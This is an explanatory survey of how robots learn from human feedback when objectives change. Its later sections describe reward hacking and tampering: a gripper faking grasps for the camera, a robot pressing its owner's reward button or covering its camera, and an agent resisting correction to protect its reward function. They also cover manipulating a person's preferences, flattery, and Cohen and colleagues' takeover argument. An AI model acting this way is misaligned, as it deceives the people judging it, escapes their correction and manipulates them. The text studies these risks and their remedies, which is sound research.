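The study compared the new method mainly with Jain and Argall's filter, but also with two methods that choose actions to reveal a person's goal and assume that the goal stays fixed. When people changed their goal, the new method found the new recipe sooner after the switch than the others did. It also made its last wrong guess earlier, which is the better measure because a robot can guess the right recipe by luck and then guess wrong again. Its guesses were right more often, and the person and robot needed few extra steps to finish. When the goal never changed,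 the new method and the filter both stopped making wrong guesses about halfway through, so tracking possible changes seems to have done little harm.

Unlike the filter, the method keeps relevant history and chooses actions that reveal the goal. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes. The filter waits for the person to do something revealing, and a version that chose actions to reveal the goal might close part of the gap.

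The test on a physical robot was a single demonstration with one of the researchers as the cook. The cook started a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait. The actions and the moment of the switch were the same for both methods. The robot had fetched yogurt and a glass, which suited either recipe. When the cook put the yogurt in the glass instead of the blender, the new method quickly detected the change, and the robot went on to fetch oatmeal and add fruit. The filter identified the smoothie but did not recognise the parfait until the final step.

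The cook said each action aloud so that the robot could identify it. The method also assumes that people take turns with the robot, never wait or repeat an action, and only pursue goals on its list. A cook who invents a new dish would look like someone who keeps changing their mind. Because the rebuilt histories always include the latest action, if the cook picks up the wrong jar, the robot may treat it as the best clue to a new recipe. The method still did better than the filter when simulated people made mistakes, but those mistakes were random, and a real cook might reach for the same wrong jar every time.

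### Moods that come and go

Some changes of objective are temporary and have a cause. A driver who is usually patient may become aggressive after another car cuts in. A robot learning one fixed reward will find the driver's answers inconsistent and treat the change as noise.

Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, instead give each mood, or *mode*, its own reward function and also learn what makes a person move between modes. The probability of moving from mode $j$ to mode $k$ after an experience $\xi$ is

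$$P(k \mid j, \xi) \propto G_{jk}\, e^{U_k(\xi)}$$

$G_{jk}$ is how likely that move is in general, and $U_k(\xi)$ is how well mode $k$ would have suited the experience. A driver who has just lost their place to another car may think aggressive driving would have prevented it, which raises $U$ for the aggressive mode.

The owner's modes might be "relaxed" and "in a hurry". If a delay makes $U$ equal to 1 for hurrying and 0 for staying relaxed, and $G$ weights both modes equally, the chance that she switches to hurrying is $e/(1+e)$, or about 0.73. If the chance of staying relaxed under $G$ is 90%, the chance that she switches falls to about 0.23.

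A single comparison between two clips can't show how moods change, so Basu and colleagues ask questions in sequence. They show the person an opening clip, then two possible continuations. After the person chooses one, they show two continuations of that. The second answer can show how events in the first part affected the person's preferences. In driving simulations, the method learned both sets of preferences and the changes between them. But it assumes that the opening clip resets the person's mood each time, and a short video probably won't stop an owner from being annoyed about a bad day at work.

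A robot may also have to infer a person's different sets of preferences from answers that nobody has labelled by mood. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) explains that pairwise comparisons are not always enough for this. Suppose an owner ranks three places for cups. On half of all days she prefers the upper shelf, then the lower shelf, then the counter, and on the other days her order is reversed. Whichever pair the robot asks about, each option wins half the time. The same would be true of a second owner whose two orders were lower shelf, upper shelf, counter and the reverse, so no number of separate pairwise answers could distinguish the two owners. Complete rankings can, because the lower shelf always comes second for the first owner and the upper shelf always comes second for the other.

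Averaging the modes instead is risky. Bıyık describes a situation in which either timid or aggressive driving would avoid an accident, but a policy that tries to follow both is likely to fail. Similarly, a robot that averaged the heights of the owner's two shelves would let go of the cup at a height between the two.

### Teachers who are still learning

An owner may also change her behaviour because she is finding out what works. She may put cups on the lower shelf for two days, get tired of bending down, and go back to the upper one. A robot that assumes she knew what she wanted all along would count those two days as evidence that she prefers the lower shelf, when they led her to reject it.

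Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, studied this with simulated demonstrators. In their simplest example, a person chooses between a button that is meant to deliver an apple and one that is meant to deliver a banana, but the machine sometimes swaps the fruit. If the person already knows how often this happens, the robot can usually infer which fruit they prefer from the button they press. It can't if the machine swaps the fruit half the time, because both buttons then give the same odds. Someone who is still learning tends to press the same button again after getting the fruit they like and switch after getting the other, so the robot can infer their preference even when the machine is completely random.

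Learners can thus be more informative than experts, but only if the robot models them as learners. Giles and Chan also tested a grid of 25 squares with 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess had a 4% chance of being right. When the robot treated a learner as an expert, or an expert as a learner, the probability it gave the true reward was barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. It usually did much better when it modeled the person as a learner but got some details of the learning process wrong. In one case, it gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% across a wide range of wrong settings.

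Experts were still more informative when people chose their actions fairly reliably. The people in these tests were also all simulated, and they used simple learning rules that the robot at least roughly knew, whereas real owners learn less predictably. The mistaken robot's inferences were worst for the earliest demonstrations. Giles and Chan say this supports the common practice of letting people try a task before researchers record them.

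### How fast should old feedback fade?

Once a robot has good evidence that the objective has changed, it has to reduce the influence of old feedback. The simplest way is to give recent feedback more weight. TAMER's simplest update already does this, because each new piece of feedback on an action multiplies the weight of all earlier feedback on that action by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

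Suppose the owner has praised the upper shelf 20 times (+1) and now punishes it every time (−1). A robot that takes a plain average of all her feedback needs 21 punishments before its estimate becomes negative. A robot that uses $\alpha = 0.2$ needs only four, but its estimate will never be more reliable than a plain average of about nine pieces of feedback, even if her objective stays the same for years. A designer should therefore choose a larger $\alpha$ if they expect frequent changes and a smaller $\alpha$ if they expect frequent mistakes.

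This update affects only the action that the owner judged. If the robot instead discounts all feedback by age, it will also forget lessons that still apply. An owner who told it once, two months ago, never to carry knives past her child would not expect time or a change of shelf to weaken that rule.

A robot can also learn as if the objective were fixed and start over when there are signs of a change. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) applies this approach to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and each choice affects only the immediate reward. The learner mostly chooses the option it currently estimates to be best, but in certain rounds it must try particular options. If a detector finds that the average reward has shifted, learning restarts. The approach performed well in tests on nine kinds of bandit problem, with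 both sudden changes and gradual drift.

The forced trials matter because a robot that uses only the upper shelf gets no feedback about the lower one. If the owner now prefers the lower shelf but still finds the upper one acceptable, the robot's feedback won't reveal the change. But in a kitchen, each trial may mean putting a cup in the wrong place on purpose, so asking the owner would often be better.

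Even a learner that explores will lag behind a changing objective. *PREFER* (2026) tested two versions of software that summarises reviews to suit each reader, using a simulated reader whose interest moved gradually from one topic to another. Both followed with a delay because they received feedback only after each summary. The version that chose its material partly at random gradually caught up, while the other recovered less well. The researchers suggest that randomness kept the first version from getting stuck on its early choices.

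### Relabelling old experience

When the objective changes, the old rewards become wrong, but the robot's arm movements still have the same effects. The robot can therefore reuse its recorded movements if it replaces the rewards attached to them.

In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a robot trains a reward model on people's comparisons between clips of its behaviour. It stores each action with the reward the model gave at the time, and an off-policy algorithm learns from this store. Whenever new comparisons change the reward model, PEBBLE recalculates every stored reward. Otherwise, the robot would learn from a mixture of old and new rewards, which can make learning unstable. On-policy methods avoid much of this problem because they don't reuse old experience, but they need far more practice.

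For example, the store may contain 500 deliveries to the upper shelf and 20 to the lower one from the robot's early experiments. After the model learns that the owner now prefers the lower shelf, relabelling turns the 500 deliveries into examples of what to avoid and the 20 into examples of what to do. The robot can start improving before it moves another cup. If it had never reached the lower shelf, relabelling would give it no examples of how to do so. PEBBLE's robots therefore begin by exploring on their own, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

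Relabelling significantly improved performance when a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE needed 1,400 comparisons from a simulated teacher to match a learner that received the true reward. An on-policy method that learned from comparisons did not match its own true-reward version, even with extra feedback. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip using only 50 comparisons they made themselves.

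In all these experiments, though, the teacher's objective stayed the same. The reward model changed only because the robot was learning more about that objective. PEBBLE keeps every past answer and continues to train the reward model on all of them. If the owner had given 1,000 answers in favour of the upper shelf before she changed her mind, her first 50 in favour of the lower one would have little effect on the model, and relabelling would apply the outdated reward to all the stored experience. A robot that has to follow a changing objective would therefore need to combine relabelling with one of the methods above for detecting a change or giving recent answers more weight.

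### Planning or relying on habits

How quickly a robot can act on a new reward also depends on how it makes decisions. A *model-based* learner plans using a model of where its actions lead and what rewards they bring. If the reward moves to the lower shelf, it can plan a new route at once. A *model-free* learner, such as Q-learning, stores only the value of each action. When a reward changes, basic Q-learning carries the change back to earlier actions by about one step per delivery. If the arm has to choose between the shelves six steps before it lets go of the cup, the robot will need about six deliveries before the change affects that choice. However, looking up a stored value takes almost no computing time, while planning can take a lot.

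People seem to use both strategies, planning while a task is new and then relying on habits. Dromnelle, Girard and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with the variability in humans reward during simulated human-robot interactions*, built a robot controller along these lines. One part plans, another relies on habits, and a third chooses between them at every step. It gives each part $E$ the score

$$-\left(H_E + \kappa\, T_E\right), \qquad \kappa = e^{-9 H_{\text{habit}}}$$

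and usually picks the higher one. $H_E$ is the entropy of that part's choice of action, which is 0 when it is certain what to do, and $T_E$ is how long it takes to decide. When the habits are very uncertain, $\kappa$ is almost zero and the controller ignores computing time. As they become certain, $\kappa$ rises towards 1, and the controller increasingly prefers the faster option.

The researchers simulated a robot arm that had to put three coloured cubes into matching boxes. It received a programmed reward when all three were in place. A simulated person could also take over and choose the box, or congratulate the arm for a correct step, which made it more likely to choose that step next time. This person forgot to respond about 10% of the time and stopped responding after a set number of interactions.

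Without any help, the planner learned quickly but earned less in the long run, because its model was only approximate. The habit learner took much longer but ended up earning reward faster. The combined controller learned quickly and reached the higher rate, with almost as little computing time as habits alone. It also depended less on the person, as the number of interactions needed for the best reward rate shows:

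| Controller | Congratulations needed | Takeovers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Habits only | 300 | 200 |
| Planning only | 50 | 50 |
| Random choice between the two | 20 | 50 |
| Choice by entropy and computing time | 30 | 50 |

A random choice between the two parts earned as much reward as the more careful rule, but the rule took much less computing time. In a harder version, where the cubes had to go into the boxes in a particular order, every controller needed hundreds of interactions to reach its best performance.

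These results show that a robot with two strategies can cope with a teacher who loses interest. The correct boxes stayed the same throughout, so it remains untested whether the robot can cope with a teacher who changes her mind about which boxes are correct. Dromnelle and colleagues had earlier used the same controller for navigation in changing environments. For future work, they list punishment, nuisance interactions, tasks in which only people give reward, changing objectives, and tests on real robots and people.

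A changed objective could be hard for this controller because its rule measures how certain the habits are, not whether they are right. Suppose the stored value is 1 for the upper shelf and 0 for the lower shelf, and the reward for the upper shelf disappears. With the researchers' settings, and treating each delivery as a single step, two unrewarded deliveries would reduce the upper shelf's value to 0.16. The habit learner would still choose that shelf more than 99.9% of the time, so the controller would not switch to planning. The planner would adapt faster because it stores only the most recent reward for each action. A designer could therefore hand control to the planner whenever a detector such as the Bayesian filter signals a change.

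### What theory guarantees when rewards drift

The standard measure of a learner's performance is its *regret*, which is how much less it earned than the best single policy would have over the same period. This can be misleading when the objective changes. Suppose the robot makes 100 deliveries and earns 1 for each cup it puts on the correct shelf, but the owner changes which shelf is correct halfway through. If the robot uses the upper shelf every time, it earns 50. No single choice of shelf would have earned more, so its regret is zero, even though it got half the deliveries wrong.

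Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments*, use a stricter measure:

$$\text{D-Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V^{\pi^{*,k},\,k} - V^{\pi^k,\,k}\right]$$

Dynamic regret compares the value of the robot's policy $\pi^k$ in each episode $k$ with that of the best policy for that episode, $\pi^{*,k}$. In the example, the dynamic regret is 50.

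The POWER algorithm resets its policy at regular intervals but keeps what it has learned about where its actions lead. These intervals should be shorter when the objective is likely to change more. The limit on its dynamic regret depends on $P_T$, the total amount by which the best policy changes over a run of $T$ steps. If $P_T$ is close to zero, the limit grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, which is about as good as possible even for a fixed objective. For moderate changes, it grows roughly as $T^{2/3}P_T^{1/3}$. If the target shelf changes once in a run, making the run 100 times longer raises the limit only about 22 times, so the limit on average loss per step falls to about a fifth. But if the best policy keeps changing substantially from one episode to the next, the limit grows as fast as $T$, and the theory no longer guarantees that the robot will improve.

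Fei and colleagues illustrate their setting with a person who teaches a robot through rewards, which may depend on how far the robot has progressed. But their assumptions are hard to meet in that example. After each step, the robot learns what reward every possible action would have earned, whereas an owner who says "no" judges only the action she saw. The designer must also know in advance roughly how much the objective will change. The effects of the robot's actions must stay the same, and similar policies must lead to similar situations.

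A simpler result shows why the robot needs feedback after it has acted. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a person whose preference switches at most $K$ times. If nothing the robot sees before acting gives information about the switches, a robot that ignores feedback on its actions makes a number of mistakes proportional to the length of the run. For example, if the preferred shelf changes once at a random point in 100 deliveries, the robot's best plan is to change shelves halfway through, and it will still be wrong about 25 times on average. A robot that uses feedback to correct itself after its first mistake following each switch makes a number of mistakes proportional to $K$, however long the run.

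That result assumes the feedback identifies the right action, as when the owner moves the cup to the lower shelf and the robot can be sure she meant to. If she only says "no", and one in ten of her signals is a mistake, a robot that changes shelves after every "no" will often change when it shouldn't.

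## Can a robot learn to influence the person who judges it?

A robot that is rewarded by its owner's praise can get more reward by carrying cups better, but also by changing what she sees, how her praise reaches it, or what she wants. If she praises it for shelving undamaged cups, it could turn a chipped cup so that the chip faces the wall. If she gives praise by pressing a button on a remote control, it could press the button itself. It could also leave cups on the counter every day until she stops minding, and then get the same praise for less work.

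The robot doesn't need to understand deception or persuasion to influence the person who judges it. If it happens to turn a chip to the wall and hears "good", its algorithm will make that movement more likely.

### Looking successful

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot whose task was to grasp objects while people judged it on video. It learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

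*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training method, which learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of clips only one or two seconds long. In most of the experiments, the judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task and took three to five seconds per comparison. Such a judge could miss a false grasp, because a flat image gives little sense of depth.

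More comparisons would not have solved the problem with the gripper, because people were mistaken about the grasp. The learned reward could predict their choices perfectly and still be wrong. Christiano and colleagues found that feedback throughout training does help when the flaw is in the learned reward rather than in people's judgment. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. A person who sees such a rally can rate it lower. The method also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, which allows for slips but not for an illusion that misleads everyone in the same way.

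OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. How reliable such a check must be depends on the robot's skill. Suppose our robot earns 1 whenever its owner, watching on video, believes it has grasped a cup. She always recognises a real grasp, but a false one fools her 90% of the time. A second camera cuts this to 20%. A robot that succeeds in half its real attempts now earns more by trying to grasp the cup than by faking it. But a beginner that succeeds 5% of the time still earns four times as much from false grasps, so it may never get the practice it needs to improve.

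If the person judging the robot gave −1 to each false grasp she noticed, the average reward for false grasps would fall to −0.6, provided she could tell them apart from real attempts that failed. Starting with demonstrations would also help, because a robot that already succeeds 40% of the time, as in *EXPO-FT*, has less to gain from only appearing to succeed.

Some faults can't be seen from any angle. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, from the standard simulated robot tasks they used, because people can't see torques on video. An owner who judges a physical arm by how its movements look might likewise teach it to carry cups in a way that wears out its motors.

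A program that replaces the human judge can also mistake failure for success. In the 2026 experiments by Mo and colleagues, a neural network gave a reward of 1 if it classified the robot arm's task as complete and 0 otherwise. A robot might find a position that the network wrongly classifies as success. For a task such as pressing a bell, a sensor inside the bell would be harder to fool.

### Tampering with the reward

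Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward a designer intends from the reward a learner observes. *Reward tampering* is inappropriate influence on the process meant to connect the two. A learner can tamper with the reward function (the rule that assigns rewards) or with the feedback that trains that function, as when our robot presses its owner's button. It can also tamper with the information the reward function receives, for example by taping a photograph of a tidy shelf over the camera. In a positive circuit, by contrast, the robot collects unintended reward without interfering with how people or software assign it.

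Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which a learner should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its observed reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times \text{diamonds in goal} + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times \text{rocks in goal}$$

The two settings, written $\Theta$, should be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they start reversed. The learner can visit a user to have them corrected, but it can also flip either setting by standing on a particular tile. A learner that maximises observed reward will set both to +1 and collect everything. A diamond and a rock together then earn 2 instead of the intended 0.

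One remedy is to have the learner judge its plans by the reward function it has now. At step $k$ it maximises

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$. Suppose our robot's software gives 1 for each cup on the shelf, and the robot could rewrite it to give 100 for standing still. If it judges both plans by the current rule, delivering 20 cups is worth 20, while rewriting the software and standing still is worth nothing.

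If the robot takes account of how a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it has an incentive to protect the current function, even from its owner. In the grid, this robot avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though it will always follow the current function, it has no incentive to avoid or seek a change. It walks past the user, receives the correction and then collects diamonds. Orseau and Armstrong used the same idea to make learners indifferent to interruptions.

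Everitt and colleagues prove that the learner in this second design has no incentive to influence its reward function, as long as that function affects only the learner and evaluates only the state of the world. The first condition is hard to meet when the reward comes from a person, because her preferences also affect what she does. If the owner comes to prefer the upper shelf, she will put her own cups there too. A robot whose current objective is to fill the upper shelf therefore has an incentive to change her preference, even if it evaluates every plan by that objective.

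### Treating praise as evidence

Another remedy is for the robot to treat feedback as evidence about what its owner wants, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot does in the off-switch game. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she wants cups on the upper shelf, and this would rise to 90% if she pressed the "good" button. If the robot presses the button itself, the estimate should stay at 50%, because the robot can do that whatever she wants.

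This works only if the designer has correctly described how feedback depends on the owner's wishes. If the description leaves out that the robot might press the button itself, the robot will take its own press as praise. Everitt and colleagues point out that the robot can't learn this relationship from its data alone, because it never observes the intended reward. Such a robot also has an incentive to get more information, which is usually helpful but could lead it to interrogate its owner forcefully.

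In a related design, the robot estimates what reward function the person would have given if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The robot's actual behaviour can't change that reward function, so the robot gains nothing by manipulating her. However, it may ignore her corrections in situations that the harmless policy would never have produced.

Tampering with the camera needs a separate solution. In another version of the grid, the learner can stick pictures of diamonds to its own lens. If it uses the same camera to find its way around, the pictures make that harder, which gives it a reason not to tamper. That deterrent is missing when the owner judges the robot with her own eyes or through a separate camera, because the robot can mislead her and still see clearly.

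One proposal bases reward on the robot's internal estimates of the state of the world. A robot that has taped a photograph over the camera may still estimate that the shelf is empty, so it would earn nothing. This only works if the reward function interprets those estimates correctly and the robot's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. An owner can't inspect the estimates directly, so she would need software to translate them.

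### Does the robot want praise or tidy shelves?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a very capable learner might tamper with its rewards even if they had always been correct. When people send a reward to show they are satisfied, the learner may conclude that sending it was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

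The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the learner as reward. Past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera read. To find out which one matters, the learner can put a different number on paper in front of the camera. If it does, the reward matches the number on the paper, so the learner then maximises the number the camera reads.

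Our robot could run the same test by pressing the "good" button once. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to the idea that the button alone determines its reward. Testing this means giving up one delivery, worth 1, and if the idea is right the robot can gain an extra 100 over the rest of the run. The expected gain is 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9, so the test is worthwhile. If the robot counts only the next five rewards and could gain an extra 1 each time, the expected gain is 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5, and it should keep delivering cups.

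The argument therefore depends on several assumptions, which Cohen sets out in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The learner has to come up with explanations for its reward at least as well as a person would. It also has to plan rationally under uncertainty, find the camera explanation reasonably plausible, and have an easy way to test it. Cohen thinks a chess program would fail the plausibility condition, because its rewards fit the simple explanation that it should win games, while the alternative involves a computer on Earth that somebody could tamper with.

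Cohen and colleagues add two assumptions, that such a learner could gain enormous power and that it would defeat people who opposed it. They conclude that it would leave no energy for humans, because it could always use more to make its future reward slightly more secure.

Cohen argues that if people told the learner that rewards from the piece of paper don't count, a slightly more complicated explanation would still fit: the reward is whatever the camera sees, except when people mark it as an error. Enough complications might make this explanation too implausible to test, and Cohen thinks that possibility deserves research. Cohen and colleagues also discuss short planning horizons, imitation and risk aversion as ways to avoid the problem, although they have concerns about each.

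The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the idea that training produces systems that seek reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a machine puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that led to the action, which probably concerned rubbish and bins. If the machine later works out what the button does, it still has no trained tendency to press it. It may avoid the button, because pressing it would train the machine to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish.

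This is a good reason not to assume that every trained robot will seek praise for its own sake. But a note added to the essay in 2023 limits its argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. COACH is broadly of this type, whereas VI-TAMER predicts human reward and plans to collect as much of it as possible. The essay also accepts that a machine might hit the button by accident while exploring, and would then be more likely to hit it again. It advises keeping the button away from the machine until the machine can foresee this effect. The same precaution makes sense for a household arm, which could easily hit a remote control left on the table while learning by trial and error.

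### Changing what the owner wants

So far the owner's wishes have stayed the same, and the robot has interfered with her view or her feedback. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study systems that can change the wishes themselves. In their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, a person has a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The next situation and the next cognitive state both depend on what the system does:

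$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, so the same action can be good under one state and bad under another. The model can describe changes in this state that the system causes as well as those that happen for the person's own reasons.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially objects and rates the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every exposure at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the totals over three steps are as follows:

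| Wishes used to judge each step | Show conspiracy theories | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's wishes at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's wishes at that moment | +100 | 0 |
| Bob's wishes at the end | +300 | 0 |

Only Bob's initial wishes favour leaving him alone. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, those wishes would favour keeping him one, and the system would steer him back to those beliefs whenever he began to change his mind.

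Following a person's initial wishes can also lead a system to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek strongly wants to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, so the system encourages him. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because it still judges by what he wanted at first.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for such a system:

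| Standard | How it judges behaviour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's wishes at each moment | Favours making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By their wishes at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | By their wishes at the start | Can lock those wishes in, or lead to a life the person comes to hate |
| Natural shifts | By the wishes they would have had without the system | Ignores any improvement in their wishes that the system could bring about, and can still cause harmful influence |
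| Constrained real-time reward | By their wishes at each moment, but the system may not alter how these develop | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | By their immediate reaction | Still permits quick manipulation, and limits what the system can achieve |
| Privileged reward | By one set of wishes that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and following it can still change the person |
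| ParetoUD | By every set of wishes the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

ParetoUD first rules out any policy that is worse than inaction according to at least one of those sets of wishes. Among the rest, it looks for a policy that can't be improved according to one set without becoming worse according to another. Bob's original wishes rule out any exposure to conspiracy theories, so only inaction remains. Under this standard, a household robot might do very little for an owner whose tastes could change in many ways.

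We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can also describe a situation in which the influence seems desirable. For example, a rehabilitation robot might persuade a patient to do exercises that she dislikes at first but later values. Most people would probably approve, but a standard that protects Bob by following his initial wishes would also stop the robot from encouraging the patient.

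### Would a short-sighted robot be safer?

In Bob's case, influence produces a net gain under the real-time standard only if the system looks at least three steps ahead. With discounting and no fixed end, the total is −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), which is positive when the discount factor γ is above 0.5. Knox and Stone's advice to use a short horizon for current robots therefore has a second benefit, because a myopic robot gains nothing from slowly changing its owner's mind.

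Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case with two sets of wishes, where the change from the first to the second is irreversible. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, causing the change scores higher under the real-time standard once the horizon is long enough.

A short horizon doesn't remove every incentive to influence people. For example, a misleading headline can attract a reader now and damage their trust later. A system with a short horizon will keep using such headlines, while one with a longer horizon could learn to avoid them. A longer horizon can therefore make influence possible, make it worth an initial loss, or let the system learn that it does harm in the end.

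Methods of teaching robots also differ in whose wishes the robot follows. Carroll and colleagues liken TAMER to the real-time standard, because people give feedback as they watch, and learning from comparisons to the final standard, because people judge behaviour afterwards. The difference hardly matters for a two-second clip of a gripper, but it could matter for a robot that spends months in somebody's home.

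### Present robots and more capable ones

Mo and colleagues' robot had to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag. It is hard to see how a robot could change what an operator wants during such a task, or what it would gain by doing so. A robot is more likely to learn to look successful without doing the task. OpenAI's simulated gripper needed only a poor camera angle and some trial and error to do this, though OpenAI doesn't report how often it happened. An owner can reduce the risk by checking results in a different way from usual, such as taking cups off the shelf and looking at them.

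Tampering with feedback is also fairly easy to prevent on a robot arm that does one job, because the designer can keep the reward software on a separate computer and the remote control out of the arm's reach. Everitt and colleagues don't expect such barriers to hold indefinitely as systems become more capable, so they look for ways to remove the incentive to tamper. They considered most learners of their time incapable of serious tampering. That judgement is now several years old, and large AI models already choose actions for some robots, including the kitchen robot that used tripwires.

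The risk of changing people's wishes is greatest for robots that talk, remember their owners and earn reward over long periods. Carroll and colleagues cite flattery by language models and clickbait in recommender systems as documented cases of unwanted influence. A robot that combined a language model with a reward for its owner's approval could learn to flatter her instead of washing her cups properly. If it also earned reward for the time she spent with it, like the public robot that Habibian and colleagues describe, it could earn more reward by making her feel lonely when it was switched off.
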